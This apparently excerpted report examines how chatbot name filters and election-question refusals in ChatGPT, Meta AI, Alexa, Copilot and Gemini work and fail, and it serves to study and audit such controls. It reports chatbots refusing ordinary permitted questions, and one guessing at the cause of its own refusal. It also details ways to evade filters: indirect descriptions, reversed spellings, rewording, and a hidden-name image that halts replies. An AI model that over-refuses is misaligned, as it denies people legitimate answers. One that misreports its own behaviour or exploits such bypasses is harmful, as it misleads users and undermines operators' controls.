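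When a user describes someone without naming them, the model has to start from the description. If its training data always had "Ilse Varnholt" before "mayor of Dunmarrow", the model might produce many facts about her when a user gives her name and none when a user gives only her office. The name filter would then block the only version of the question that the model could answer. A tester who saw both versions fail might wrongly conclude that the filter had blocked both.

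Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 about real celebrities. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time, even though they counted one correct answer in ten tries as a success. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with invented people because they couldn't inspect the training data. They also note that OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 not to reveal information about individuals, which might explain part of the result. But Llama-1 models without such training were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

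When a model doesn't connect a description to a name, it isn't always a failure of this kind. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes that "B is A" isn't always a valid reversal of "A is B". If Ilse Varnholt was a surveyor, a user who mentions "a surveyor" may not mean her, so a model that doesn't name her hasn't made a mistake.

The figures for GPT-4 are three years old, and later work suggests that the problem depends heavily on word order in the training data. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reports that accuracy became nearly identical in both directions when the training data contained both orders. Text about well-known people probably contains both, since a journalist can write either "Ilse Varnholt, the mayor" or "the mayor, Ilse Varnholt". If so, indirect descriptions should work best for people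 who are written about often.

Researchers can also reduce the problem deliberately. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) raised a small model's success on reversal tasks from near zero to 50% by changing its fine-tuning data. But *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) found signs that models trained with other remedies store the two directions of a fact as separate entries. Trying to delete a fact from such a model might remove only one direction.

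In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) ask whether a model that gets a fact wrong never stored it or just can't retrieve it. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They count a fact as stored if the model usually reproduces it when given the text that preceded it in the original. They count it as known only if the model usually answers all four of their questions about it correctly. Two of the questions ask for the second item in the original text, and two ask for the first.

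The leading models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts. But they couldn't recall 25–33% of them without "thinking", or working through intermediate steps before answering. Obscure facts and reversed questions caused a disproportionate share of the failures. On multiple-choice questions, though, the models were no worse at recognising the answer to a reversed question than to a direct one. A user couldn't get past an input check by offering a choice of names, because the listed name would have to be among them.

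Thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that the models had stored but couldn't recall directly. So an operator who switches on a product's reasoning mode could get more misses without changing the list. The reasoning may contain the name, but that can set off the output check only if the operator applies the check to text the user doesn't see.

Web search removes much of the remaining difficulty. Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could easily reverse a fact when it was in the prompt, and an assistant adds its search results to the prompt. The assistant could look up the mayor of Dunmarrow in 2018 and find both her name and the harbour story on one page, even if the model had learned neither in training. It could look up a recent nickname in the same way. Search also makes the answer more likely to include her name, because the model is using a page that contains it, so an output check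 might catch more. An operator could also filter the search results, but an article that calls her "the mayor" throughout would still pass the filter.

### Suppositions and stories

Hypothetical framing presents a question as a supposition, a story or a general case, whereas indirect description changes how the question identifies a person. The two are easy to confuse because a user can do both at once. "Suppose Ilse Varnholt had kept the harbour open. Would the town have lost money?" is hypothetical, but a name filter still blocks it because it contains her name. The direct question "What did the mayor of Dunmarrow do about the harbour?" gets through because it doesn't name her.

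Framing can matter when a control depends on what the user seems to want. Suppose the system prompt bars the assistant from judging whether real politicians broke the law. The assistant might treat a question about a mayor in a novel as outside the rule, or it might decline because the fictional mayor obviously stands for a real one. Trained refusals can also depend on whether a request sounds like a plan or a thought experiment.

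Kripke's distinction matters in practice when a user combines a hypothetical with a description. "Suppose Ilse Varnholt had lost the election. Would she have closed the harbour?" is about Varnholt. If the user replaces "she" with "the mayor", the question is probably about her rival, who would have had the job. The user could get past the name filter but receive an answer about the wrong person.

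A general question may not refer to anyone. The answer to "Can a mayor close a harbour without a council vote?" could tell the user everything they wanted to know about the Dunmarrow affair. But an operator who only wanted to stop the assistant from discussing Ilse Varnholt has little reason to count that answer as one the list should have blocked.

Anyone testing a product therefore has to vary the name and the framing separately, which takes four versions of each question. If a tester removes the name and adds a story in one step, and the assistant then answers, the tester cannot tell which change caused that.

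### What mathematicians have proved about filters

A classifier might catch the harbour question, but filters that assess meaning also have proven limits. Glukhov and colleagues prove that if a model can transform its text however the user asks, and the user may be able to reverse a transformation that the filter can't, no output check can separate permitted from forbidden meanings, short of allowing everything or nothing. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that if certain cryptographic puzzles exist, some models have harmful prompts that no input check running much faster than the model can tell from harmless ones.

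Both proofs concern the worst case, and neither gives an error rate for a filter in an ordinary product. Ball and colleagues accept that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way.

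## Case reports: blocked names in ChatGPT and Meta AI

ChatGPT and Meta AI, the assistant in Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, have refused to discuss certain people by name. Several of these people had complained that the chatbots made false claims about them. Neither OpenAI nor Meta gave a technical account of its filter, so most of the evidence comes from users' experiments, press reports and a lawsuit.

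### From Brian Hood to "David Mayer"

In late March 2023, lawyers for Brian Hood, the mayor of Hepburn Shire in Australia, wrote to OpenAI about ChatGPT output that falsely stated he had gone to prison for bribery. Hood was the whistleblower who had reported the bribery. Prakash (2023), in *ChatGPT falsely accused a mayor of bribery*, reported that the lawyers gave OpenAI 28 days to correct the error. Hood was considering what would have been the first known defamation case over ChatGPT's answers.

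The dispute ended in April 2023, when OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements, according to Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024). But ChatGPT then began to fail at any mention of Hood's name, even in a harmless question. Ars Technica's reporters noticed this in mid-2023. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* reports that a reader had pointed it out about a month after Hood threatened to sue.

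Few people noticed the blocks until late November 2024, when Reddit users asked why ChatGPT couldn't say "David Mayer". Many people have that name, and nobody could work out which one OpenAI might have meant. Users and journalists then tried other names. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported that "Jonathan Zittrain" and "Jonathan Turley" had the same effect, and by early December the list had grown to six. For each name, ChatGPT showed an error such as "I'm unable to produce a response" and ended the chat.

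| Blocked name | Who he is | Known complaint or request |
|---|---|---|
| Brian Hood | Australian mayor | Threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 |
| Jonathan Turley | US law professor | Wrote in 2023 that ChatGPT had defamed him |
| Guido Scorza | Italian data-protection lawyer | Posted about using EU law to have ChatGPT's data on him deleted |
| Jonathan Zittrain | Harvard law professor | None, and he says he didn't ask for a block |
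| David Faber | Presenter on the US channel CNBC | None known |
| David Mayer | Unclear which person | None known |

The filter was not new. Turley (2024) says in *Ghosted by ChatGPT* that people who looked him up had been getting the error for more than a year. Zittrain had also noticed it some time earlier and didn't know the reason.

### Signs of an output check

Ars Technica found that the names caused no problems in OpenAI's API, which developers use to access its models, or in the Playground, its site for testing them. Willison (2024), a software developer who linked to the article, also noted that the problem affected only the consumer apps. If the model had learned to refuse these names, developers would probably have seen refusals too. This isn't conclusive, because the app and the API may have used different versions of the model. An instruction in ChatGPT's system prompt would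 also have affected only the app.

The way the answers ended is better evidence. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024), ChatGPT began to answer "Who is David Mayer?", stopped partway, deleted what it had written and showed the error. An input check would have stopped the question before the model wrote anything. A trained refusal or a system-prompt rule could make the model switch to a refusal mid-sentence, but the model can't remove words already on the user's screen, so other software must have deleted them. The sequence fits a product that shows text as the model produces it and checks it a moment later.

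Users also tried to get the name out of ChatGPT with puzzles. 404 Media reports that ChatGPT failed even when someone asked it to read "reyam divad" from right to left. The name would have appeared only in the answer. OpenAI could have put the reversed spelling on an input list, but it would have had to anticipate every other puzzle too. Zittrain described the same problem with ordinary questions. The Berkman Klein Center (2024), the Harvard research centre he directs, quotes him as saying that ChatGPT broke down when his name was the answer.

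OpenAI nearly confirmed this explanation when it said that one of its tools had mistakenly flagged "David Mayer" and "prevented it from appearing in responses". Those words describe an output check, though a spokesperson might use them loosely.

It is less clear whether ChatGPT also had an input check. 404 Media says that typing "David Mayer" anywhere in a prompt ended the chat. An input check could explain this, but so could an output check, because an answer to a question about David Mayer almost always contains his name. A tester would need to put the name in a question that the model can answer without repeating it, such as how many letters the name has. None of the reports describes such a test.

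The trigger was probably the exact name. Some users suspected that OpenAI had blocked David Mayer de Rothschild, a member of the banking family, but ChatGPT readily answered questions about "David de Rothschild", according to The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI also restored "David Mayer" within about a week of the Reddit discussion, while the other five names stayed blocked, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things*. An operator can delete one entry from a list in moments, but removing one trained refusal while leaving five others in place would be much harder.

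### Talking about someone without the name

Most people who experimented with ChatGPT in 2024 were trying to make it say a blocked name, which an output check is good at preventing. They were not testing whether ChatGPT would discuss the person without using the name, the one case in the earlier two-by-two table that neither check can stop.

There is a little evidence that ChatGPT will discuss a person whose name it blocks. Ted Rall, an American political cartoonist, found in 2025 that ChatGPT had blocked his name too. In 2023, he had written a newspaper article headed "ChatGPT Libeled Me. Can I Sue?" In *ChatGPT Is Disappearing Its Enemies*, Rall says that a fellow cartoonist had a long conversation with ChatGPT about Rall's situation, although it still wouldn't say Rall's name. In the passage Rall quotes, ChatGPT calls him "he" and says that erasing someone over one article would be "deeply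 troubling".

So the filter let through a discussion of a person whose name it blocked, but the colleague had supplied the facts and ChatGPT mostly repeated them. The conversation doesn't show that a user could have learned anything new about Rall by describing him. An anonymous commenter on Turley's column also wrote that he "had to delete Turley's name to get any response", but he didn't include the whole exchange.

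Rall also asked ChatGPT who had won a certain prize or written a certain book, when he was the answer. He says it "either lies or refuses to answer", which he took as a sign that it was determined to deny his existence. An output check could explain the refusals but not the false answers, because a check that only deletes text can't make the model name somebody else. The model may have been unable to recall his name from the description and guessed, as in the experiments on reversed facts. If so, ChatGPT would have given some of the same wrong answers without any filter.

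One comment under Rall's column doesn't fit this account. A reader typed "Ted Rall" and got the fixed reply. He then typed his own name and got it again, followed by a sentence beginning "Ted Rall is an American editorial cartoonist". He thought ChatGPT had switched on a web search between the two attempts. If he was right, the output check may not have covered every kind of answer, but nobody seems to have verified this single comment.

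The filter clearly kept the names off the screen, but how well it stopped the false claims is unknown. Nobody seems to have published the most useful test, which is to describe a blocked person and see whether ChatGPT repeats one of its old false claims about him in an answer that doesn't name him.

### OpenAI's statements and the dispute over its reasons

OpenAI first said that ChatGPT might sometimes withhold information about people to protect their privacy. Within a few days, it said that it had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake and had fixed the problem. Deccan Herald's *Why wouldn’t ChatGPT say this dead professor’s name?*, a republished New York Times report, adds that the tool involved flagged names to protect privacy. OpenAI's spokesperson, Metin Parlak, said the company didn't comment on individual cases.

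The two statements are compatible, because OpenAI could have had a privacy tool that blocked five of the names as intended and the sixth by accident. But the company didn't explain what the tool looked for, who had put the other names on the list, or how many more there were.

Ars Technica's headline said "we know why". Techdirt called that false and said the article offered little more than everyone else's speculation. Benj Edwards, who wrote the article, replied in Techdirt's comments that the names were on a hard-coded filter that originated with the Hood settlement in April 2023 and existed to stop ChatGPT from inventing things about people. He added that OpenAI read his articles and hadn't disputed this.

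Edwards makes a good case for how the filter worked, a fairly good one for when it began, and a weaker one for why each name was on it. He writes only that the first name filter "possibly" appeared in April 2023 and that the other names are "likely" on it because of similar complaints. OpenAI's silence adds little evidence, since the company had said it wouldn't discuss individual cases.

Complaints explain some of the names. Hood threatened legal action, Turley and Rall wrote articles about false claims, and Scorza seems to have used the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law that lets people ask companies to correct or delete data about them. But Zittrain had made no complaint, and Techdirt could find no reason for Faber's inclusion. Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, sued OpenAI for defamation in 2023, yet Ars Technica found that his name caused no error, so OpenAI apparently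 did not block everyone who took legal action.

Journalists also tested the theory that names were blocked because of the New York Times's copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, which cited work by both Turley and Zittrain. But the lawsuit cited thousands of other articles too, and ChatGPT answered normally when Ars Technica and 404 Media tried the names of some of the people who wrote them.

The known names may also make complaints look more important than they were. Users could discover a block only by trying a name, and they were more likely to try the names of people who had publicly fallen out with OpenAI. According to The Wall Street Journal, anyone can ask the company to remove or limit access to data about them. If a private person had made such a request and been added to the list, hardly anyone would have tried their name in ChatGPT.

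After OpenAI removed the block on "David Mayer", New York Times reporters asked ChatGPT why it hadn't been able to say the name. It replied, "I'm not sure what happened there!" ChatGPT gave The Independent a more confident answer, crediting updates that improved the model's "comprehension and coverage". A model has no special information about separate software that checks its answers, so this explanation was probably a guess. A chatbot's explanation of its own refusal is therefore weak evidence of the cause.

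### Correcting one false fact

Hood wanted OpenAI to correct a false claim, but ChatGPT ended up unable to discuss him at all. A 2024 complaint to Austria's data protection authority suggests why. The Austrian privacy group noyb filed it on behalf of an unnamed public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. The privacy campaigner Max Schrems told Fortune (2024) that he was the complainant.

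Schrems had asked OpenAI to correct or erase the date, and OpenAI said it couldn't. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), the company said it could filter or block data on prompts such as his name, but only by blocking all information about him. This is a summary by noyb, the other party to the dispute, but it fits the name blocks that users discovered seven months later.

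OpenAI might have found it hard to block only the false statements about a person. Suppose an assistant says that Ilse Varnholt was born in 1961, when the right year is 1964. The operator could block any answer that contains both her name and "1961", but the model might give 1962 next time. The filter would also block a true statement that Varnholt's parents moved to Dunmarrow in 1961. An operator who blocks her name doesn't have to predict the model's next mistake, but users also lose correct information about her.

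Turley described the logic similarly, saying that ChatGPT can't tell a false story about a person it doesn't discuss. He hadn't sued or asked for a block. He had expected OpenAI to correct the error, but it never contacted him. In his view, the law may need to recognise a "right to be known" as well as the right to be forgotten. The same filter may have been closer to what Scorza asked for, since he apparently wanted ChatGPT to forget him.

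OpenAI has since used at least one other remedy. In March 2025, noyb complained that ChatGPT had falsely described a Norwegian man as a murderer. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim*, OpenAI had by then updated its model to correct the claim, but noyb pursued the complaint. Researchers are also working on unlearning, which changes a model so that it no longer produces particular information.

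### Namesakes, class lists and planted names

The best-known David Mayer among the candidates was a theatre historian in Manchester who died in 2023 at the age of 94. His name was on a terrorism watch list because a Chechen militant had used it as an alias. The New York Times reports that in the professor's last years the match stopped him from travelling, froze some of his financial transactions and blocked academic correspondence. OpenAI wouldn't say whether any of this had to do with ChatGPT's block, but his experience shows how much trouble a name match can cause the wrong person. Reuben Binns, a computer scientist at Oxford, told The Wall Street Journal that data protection needs a way to distinguish people who share a name.

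A name block can also ruin a task that isn't about the person. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list that includes a student called David Mayer. An output check would stop the answer when it reached his name, so the teacher would lose the whole list. Some products can mask the blocked words and keep the rest, but ChatGPT ended the conversation. The business magazine Entrepreneur found that users couldn't type another message after the error. They could only regenerate the answer, which produced the same error.

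The fixed reply also encouraged rumours. 404 Media counted five threads about "David Mayer" on a Reddit conspiracy forum, many of them about the Rothschild family, a frequent target of antisemitic conspiracy theories. David Mayer de Rothschild said he had never asked for his name to be removed. A more specific message, such as one saying that ChatGPT had withheld the answer because of a privacy rule, might have prevented some of this, but it would also have revealed more about the person than a vague error does.

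Once the names were public, anyone could use them to make ChatGPT stop. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, put "David Mayer" in barely legible type in a picture of a mathematical equation. When a user gave ChatGPT the picture, it stopped mid-reply, and the user might not have known why. This is a small denial-of-service attack, since it stops the assistant from working but doesn't steal anything.

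Ars Technica suggested that a website owner could keep ChatGPT from processing a page by hiding a blocked name in its text. This seems possible but less reliable than Goodside's trick. If ChatGPT only checked its answers, the name would have to appear in the answer to cause an error, and a summary of a long page could easily leave out the hidden name. The attack would be more reliable if ChatGPT also checked its input, including retrieved pages. Ars Technica also expected ChatGPT to have trouble answering questions about its article on the blocked names, because the article contained them.

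### Are any of the names still blocked?

The latest published test with a clear date appears to be from April 2025, when MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative campaign group, repeatedly asked ChatGPT "Who is Jonathan Turley?" and got "I'm unable to produce a response." ChatGPT did answer a question about Nina Jankowicz, a former Biden administration official with whom Turley has often disagreed, and the group saw the difference as political censorship.

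The test is simple enough that the group's politics are no reason to doubt the result, which agrees with earlier reports by journalists. The group's interpretation is less convincing, because Rall and Hood would be unlikely choices for a list with a political purpose. Rall argues the left's side on a political podcast, and he reported a block on his own name in the same month. Hood is a local mayor in Australia.

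OpenAI has replaced its models several times since then and could have changed the filter without announcing it. Without a published test from 2026, nobody outside the company can say with confidence whether any of the names are still blocked. Testing a name once in the consumer app would give a good indication of whether it is.

### Robby Starbuck and Meta AI

Robby Starbuck is an American activist who campaigns against companies' diversity programmes. On 5 August 2024, he saw a screenshot of a Meta AI response that falsely placed him at the US Capitol riot on 6 January 2021. He says he was at home in Tennessee. He complained to Meta the same day, and in April 2025 he sued the company in Delaware for defamation, seeking more than $5 million.

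According to the *Complaint* (Starbuck, 2025), a lawyer for Meta told Starbuck's lawyer on 23 August 2024 that the company had made "enhancements" to prevent inaccurate answers about him and considered the matter closed. But in December, by Starbuck's account, Meta AI repeated the false claim to one of his relatives and a colleague.

By April 2025, people who asked about Starbuck on Meta AI's website were getting a stock refusal: "Sorry, I can't help you with this request right now." The complaint includes screenshots from about 11 April. In it, Starbuck argues that the refusal made things worse, because users would wonder what he had done to get his name banned.

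Meta AI would still discuss Starbuck if the user didn't start with his name. In April, Starbuck asked who had received credit for changing diversity policies at IBM, Walmart and Tractor Supply, and Meta AI named him. In its next reply, it said he had been involved in the riot. So a user who had never heard of Starbuck could get his name and the false claim about him in two messages, even though asking about him by name produced only an apology.

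Around 21 April, a colleague of Starbuck's asked Meta AI's voice feature about him and told him what it had said. Starbuck then recorded his own conversation with it. According to the complaint, the voice feature repeated the old claim, added new ones and advised companies not to hire him. Meta had launched the feature in its messaging apps the previous September, whereas the stock refusals in the complaint came from the website. Meta may not have applied the filter to voice conversations. Or the speech-to-text software may have spelled his name differently, for instance as "Robbie", which an exact match would have missed. The complaint doesn't contain enough detail to choose between these explanations.

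All this comes from one party's complaint. Starbuck and his lawyers chose which exchanges to include, and they had a reason to choose the worst ones. They didn't report how many times he asked a question before he got the answer they quoted. They also didn't use Meta's logs, which would show how often the filter failed.

Meta's public response supports part of the account. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, apologised to Starbuck on X and said that "the fix we put in place didn't address the underlying problem" (quoted in Parvini, 2025, *Robby Starbuck files defamation lawsuit against Meta*). Kaplan thereby accepted that Meta AI had given bad answers, but he didn't say what the fix was or confirm that a description could get past it.

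Meta dropped the stock refusal almost immediately. On 2 May, Deseret News, a newspaper in Utah, found that Meta AI was again answering simple questions about Starbuck. Its answers included descriptions of his career and lawsuit, and a statement that Meta's chatbot had made false claims about him. Other chatbots could already do this. The complaint includes screenshots in which ChatGPT and xAI's Grok consulted public sources and found no evidence that he had been at the riot. These are selected examples too, but they show that a chatbot can sometimes discuss a false claim accurately, so refusing to discuss the person wasn't the only option.

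The two sides settled in August 2025. Fox Business' *Robby Starbuck, Meta settle lawsuit over AI chatbot defamation claim* quotes a joint statement in which they agreed to work together to reduce political bias and invented answers. The magazine Attitude reports that Starbuck was to advise Meta and that the company didn't disclose whether it had paid him. Because they settled, no trial established what Meta AI had said or how the filter worked.

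### How the two filters differed

ChatGPT and Meta AI both refused when a user typed a blocked name, but they behaved differently when the name was the answer.

| What the user did | ChatGPT | Meta AI, according to the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Typed the blocked name | Error message, end of chat | Stock refusal |
| Asked a question whose answer was the name | Usually the same error | An answer with the name in it |
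| Used another route to the company's models | Developers got normal answers | The voice feature repeated the false claim |

Most likely, OpenAI checked the model's answers and Meta checked only the user's questions. Several independent reports and OpenAI's own wording support this for ChatGPT. The evidence for Meta AI is mainly one exchange of two messages, in which it used Starbuck's name in both replies. An output check for that name should have stopped the first reply.

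The evidence about Meta AI has two gaps. The complaint dates the exchange only to April 2025, so it doesn't strictly prove that the stock refusal was in place when Starbuck asked his question. But it says the false claims still appeared when people asked about him "without using his full name", which implies that the refusal and the exchange date from the same period. The complaint also omits the wording of his second message. An input check for his name should have stopped that message if it contained "Robby Starbuck", but would have had nothing to match if he wrote "he" instead.

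Even if the stock refusal was in place, Meta may not have used a word list. A classifier that looked for questions about Starbuck, or a system-prompt rule against discussing him, could have recognised his name and missed the description of his campaigns. The exchange is evidence against an output check for his name, but it isn't enough to tell which of these other controls Meta used.

An output check like ChatGPT's would have stopped Meta AI from naming Starbuck in its first reply. A user who didn't already know that he had run the campaigns would then have had trouble connecting any later claim to him, but the model could still have written "He was at the riot" to a user who did know.

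## Tests of deployed assistants on political figures

### Alexa's missing override

A video that spread on X on 3 September 2024 shows a woman asking Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, why she should vote for Donald Trump. Alexa replies that it can't provide content that promotes a specific party or candidate. She asks the same question about Kamala Harris, and Alexa gives her several reasons. Other users tried it and appeared to get the same answers. Trump's spokesman accused Amazon of interfering in the election.

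Fox Business' *Amazon Alexa's pro-Harris responses weren't pre-programmed* attributes the responses to a gap in Alexa's "manual overrides", fixed replies that Amazon's information team had set up for certain questions. The team had covered Trump and Joe Biden but not Harris, who entered the race when Biden withdrew on 21 July. It had left her out because very few people were asking about her. In the 43 days before the video, users asked Alexa for reasons to vote for Trump 14,000 times and for reasons to vote for Harris 225 times.

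All of this comes from one unnamed source familiar with a briefing Amazon gave to House Judiciary Committee staff. The source said Amazon learned of the problem within an hour of the post and added an override for Harris within two. The counts therefore reached the public third-hand, and Amazon had good reason to prefer an innocent explanation.

The Washington Post's *Amazon's Alexa favored Harris over Trump after AI upgrade* (2024) relies on internal Amazon documents. According to these documents, the answer about Harris came from Info LLM, a language model that Amazon had added to Alexa in late 2023 to make it more accurate. They also show that, soon after someone reported the error, employees manually blocked questions about reasons to support one candidate over another. The Post doesn't mention the question counts or say that Harris lacked an override that Biden had.

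The two accounts are compatible. Info LLM would explain how Alexa could produce an argument for Harris, and the missing override would explain why nothing stopped it. The wording of the answers supports this. Fox News Digital asked about Harris on two occasions before the fix and got two different arguments, and the video contains a third, as expected if a model wrote a new answer each time. By contrast, the refusals about Trump quoted by Fox Business and the Post differ by only a few words, so either Amazon had two versions or one of the outlets transcribed it loosely.

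Trump's name wasn't enough to trigger the override. Another user asked, "Why should I not vote for Donald Trump?", and Alexa gave several reasons, including concerns about his stance on immigration. The question has nearly all the words of the one Alexa refused, so the override seems to have covered a type of question about Trump, and adding "not" took the user outside it. An Amazon employee noted that workers then added a "block for the given response", which sounds like a patch for that one answer.

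If Amazon chose its overrides by the number of questions, it was bound to be late with a new candidate. Harris had been in the race for six weeks by then, and five questions a day were still too few to prompt action. According to Fox Business's source, Amazon has since added overrides for all candidates and for some other election questions. When the Post tried Alexa after the fix, it got at least three stock replies, including one saying that bots shouldn't influence elections. Neither outlet reports asking Alexa for reasons to vote for "the Democratic candidate", which would have shown whether the new overrides depended on Harris's name.

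### Election questions in ten languages

Amazon's engineers could look up the cause of Alexa's answers, but outsiders have to infer it. They usually do this through what researchers call an audit, asking several products the same questions and changing one thing at a time.

In spring 2024, AI Forensics, a non-profit that investigates technology platforms, worked with the Dutch television programme Nieuwsuur and found that chatbots would help plan campaigns to mislead voters or keep them at home. Microsoft and Google responded by making their chatbots refuse election questions. In July 2024, Romano, Stanusch and colleagues tested how well the new controls worked. Their study, *(S)elected Moderation*, is the most detailed audit of election questions.

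They wrote 100 questions that a citizen might ask, 50 about that year's European Parliament election and 50 about the US presidential election. They put each one to Microsoft's Copilot twice in each of ten languages, for a total of 2,000 queries, all from Dutch internet addresses. Refusals were easy to identify because Copilot always used the same sentence: "Looks like I can't respond to this topic. Explore Bing Search results." In the web page's code, this sentence also appeared in an element called "meta-disclaimer", while ordinary answers appeared in a text block. The reply is a refusal because Copilot states that it can't respond, even though it also sends the user to a search engine, as a deflection might.

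Copilot refused about half of the questions on each election, but the rate depended heavily on the language.

| Language | EU election questions refused | US election questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| English | 90% | 96% |
| Polish | 80% | 68% |
| Italian | 74% | About half |
| French | 72% | 74% |
| Spanish | 58% | About half |
| German | 28% | 20% |
| Romanian | 20–30% | 64% |
| Swedish | 20–30% | About half |
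| Greek | 20–30% | 20% |

Copilot also refused 20–30% of the EU questions in Dutch, the tenth language. A German voter could get answers in German to most of the questions that Copilot refused in English. The number of speakers doesn't explain the pattern, since German is the EU's second most spoken language and Copilot was much stricter in Polish. Microsoft may have had less data for some languages or may have overlooked them.

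Copilot's refusal rates also differed between the two elections, and the direction of the difference depended on the language. Twenty of the questions came in two versions that differed only in which election they named. In Italian, Copilot refused 95% of the EU versions but only half of the US ones. In Spanish, it refused the US versions more often, by 39 percentage points. These differences cancelled out across all languages, so an auditor who reported only the average would have concluded that Copilot treated the two elections alike.

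Romano and colleagues compared Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT on the same sample of 100 questions in English, German, Polish, Dutch and Romanian, typing them into Gemini and ChatGPT by hand. Gemini refused 98 and Copilot about half. They detected no separate election control in ChatGPT, although it sometimes replied that it lacked the data to answer.

Gemini's two misses both occurred on requests in German for the latest election news. It answered with links to YouTube Music, most of them unrelated to the election. Gemini may have passed these requests to a music feature that the election control didn't cover. If so, the misses had more to do with how Google had assembled the product than with the wording of the requests.

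The control also disappeared when the researchers used developer interfaces instead of the app. They sent three Gemini models and eight OpenAI models each the same ten requests for campaign material, all of which Gemini's web version had refused. None of the 110 replies was a refusal. Google had evidently added the control to its app, not to the models, much as OpenAI seems to have done with its blocked names.

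### Which words set off the refusal

Romano and colleagues also tried to find which words triggered refusals. In an experiment in April and May 2024, they removed election words from a request one by one until the chatbot answered, repeating each request three times because the answers varied. Far fewer words triggered refusals in Copilot than in Gemini. In Polish, only one word seemed to trigger them in Copilot, which answered nine of the ten requests. By July, Copilot was refusing 80% of EU election questions in Polish. The two tests used different questions, but the gap is large enough to suggest that Microsoft had extended its blocking of election questions in between.

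In July they took ten questions on each election, in five languages, and changed only the term for the place or office, which gave 500 versions.

| Term for the election | Refused by Copilot |
|---|---|
| "US presidential" | 98% |
| "American presidential" | 96% |
| "US" | 84% |
| "European parliamentary" | 81% |
| "EU" | 80% |
| "Euro" | 62% |

A user who asked about the "Euro elections" was more likely to get an answer than one who asked about the "EU elections", though both terms meant the same vote. The effect of a term also varied by language. "European Union" was among the terms Copilot refused most often in Polish and least often in German and Romanian.

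Copilot cannot have refused every message containing the word "election", because swapping "EU" for "Euro" changed how often it refused. A list of longer phrases could produce this pattern, as could a classifier that gave "Euro elections" a lower score because the expression was rare in its training data. Chance may also have contributed, since each term appeared in only about 50 versions and the difference between 98% and 84% is about seven refusals. Romano and colleagues could show that wording mattered, but only Microsoft could say what rule Copilot followed.

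The audit's rates are shares of questions refused, so a high rate is good only if the operator wants to refuse all election questions. AI Forensics argues that chatbots should do so because they make too many mistakes. It had earlier found factual errors in 30% of Copilot's answers to simple election questions. In the July test, ChatGPT said that no EU country makes voting in European elections compulsory, when five do. But voters should be able to ask whether voting is compulsory. If the operator only wants to prevent false or manipulative answers, refusing a question the model would have answered correctly is a false refusal. Gemini's 98% refusal rate would then include many false refusals.

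### How quickly the results go out of date

Three months later, Romano's colleagues repeated part of the Copilot test and found far fewer refusals in English and Polish. Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025) report in *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* that they put 50 EU election questions to Copilot by hand in English, Polish, Dutch and Romanian. The refusal rate had fallen from 90% to 30% in English and from 80% to 28% in Polish, and was now about 30% in all four languages. Copilot had become more consistent across languages, as AI Forensics had recommended, but only because it had stopped refusing most questions in the languages where its refusal rate had been high.

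Microsoft hadn't announced this, and Stanusch and colleagues found it by chance. Microsoft may have decided that the questions no longer mattered much after the EU election in June, or it may have replaced the control with a better one that blocked fewer harmless questions. The researchers couldn't tell which, because both would look the same from outside.

A company can also change its product in response to the audit itself. AlgorithmWatch, a research and campaign group, tested Copilot, Gemini and two versions of ChatGPT's model with 817 prompts about three German state elections in September 2024. It told the companies what it had found about the 1 September elections in Thuringia and Saxony, then checked for changes in answers about the Brandenburg election three weeks later. Only the answers from Microsoft's Copilot changed. Marsh's *In the run-up to the German federal state elections*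 reports that the companies had claimed to have "blocking" mechanisms for election questions, but concludes that the chatbots still weren't reliable sources on politics.

New features can also have their own refusal behaviour. AI Forensics' *Searching for Moderation* reports that ChatGPT's search function, which OpenAI launched in autumn 2024, refused election questions much less predictably than Copilot or Gemini did. Asking it each question only once would therefore reveal little about when it refuses.

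These tests all date from 2024, and Google has released several generations of Gemini since then. Gemini's 98% rate and Copilot's 30% are therefore not safe guides to how the two chatbots treat questions about the US midterm elections in November 2026. An auditor could easily adapt the 2024 questions, but would need to ask each one several times in the consumer apps, record the date, and repeat the test before and after polling day, because a rate measured in July could be out of date by October.

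### The same politician in another language

Election questions need not mention anyone by name. Two other studies asked chatbots about named politicians.

Urman and Makhortykh (2025), in *The silence of the LLMs*, compared ChatGPT, Google's Bard (now Gemini) and Bing Chat (now Copilot). They asked about Vladimir Putin and his government in Russian, Ukrainian and English, and about Russian opposition figures and US and Ukrainian politicians for comparison. The comparison helps distinguish refusals specific to Putin from refusals to discuss politicians in general.

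Bard consistently refused questions about Putin in Russian, even when the answer was available through Google Search, so a lack of information can't have been the reason. Urman and Makhortykh also found that Bard's refusals generally matched the censorship guidelines that Russian authorities had given to the search company Yandex, as far as leaked Yandex data revealed them. This doesn't show that Google used those guidelines, because a company that blocked the most sensitive subjects in Russian for fear of false answers about the war would end up with a similar list. Bard's replies alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, but the effect on a Russian reader is the same either way.

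Urman and Makhortykh later found that Gemini withheld more political information than Google had publicly acknowledged. Bard refused some questions but was still more likely than the other chatbots to make false claims about opponents of the Russian government, such as Alexei Navalny and Volodymyr Zelenskyy. The newer OpenAI models made fewer errors, though they made more in Russian and Ukrainian than in English.

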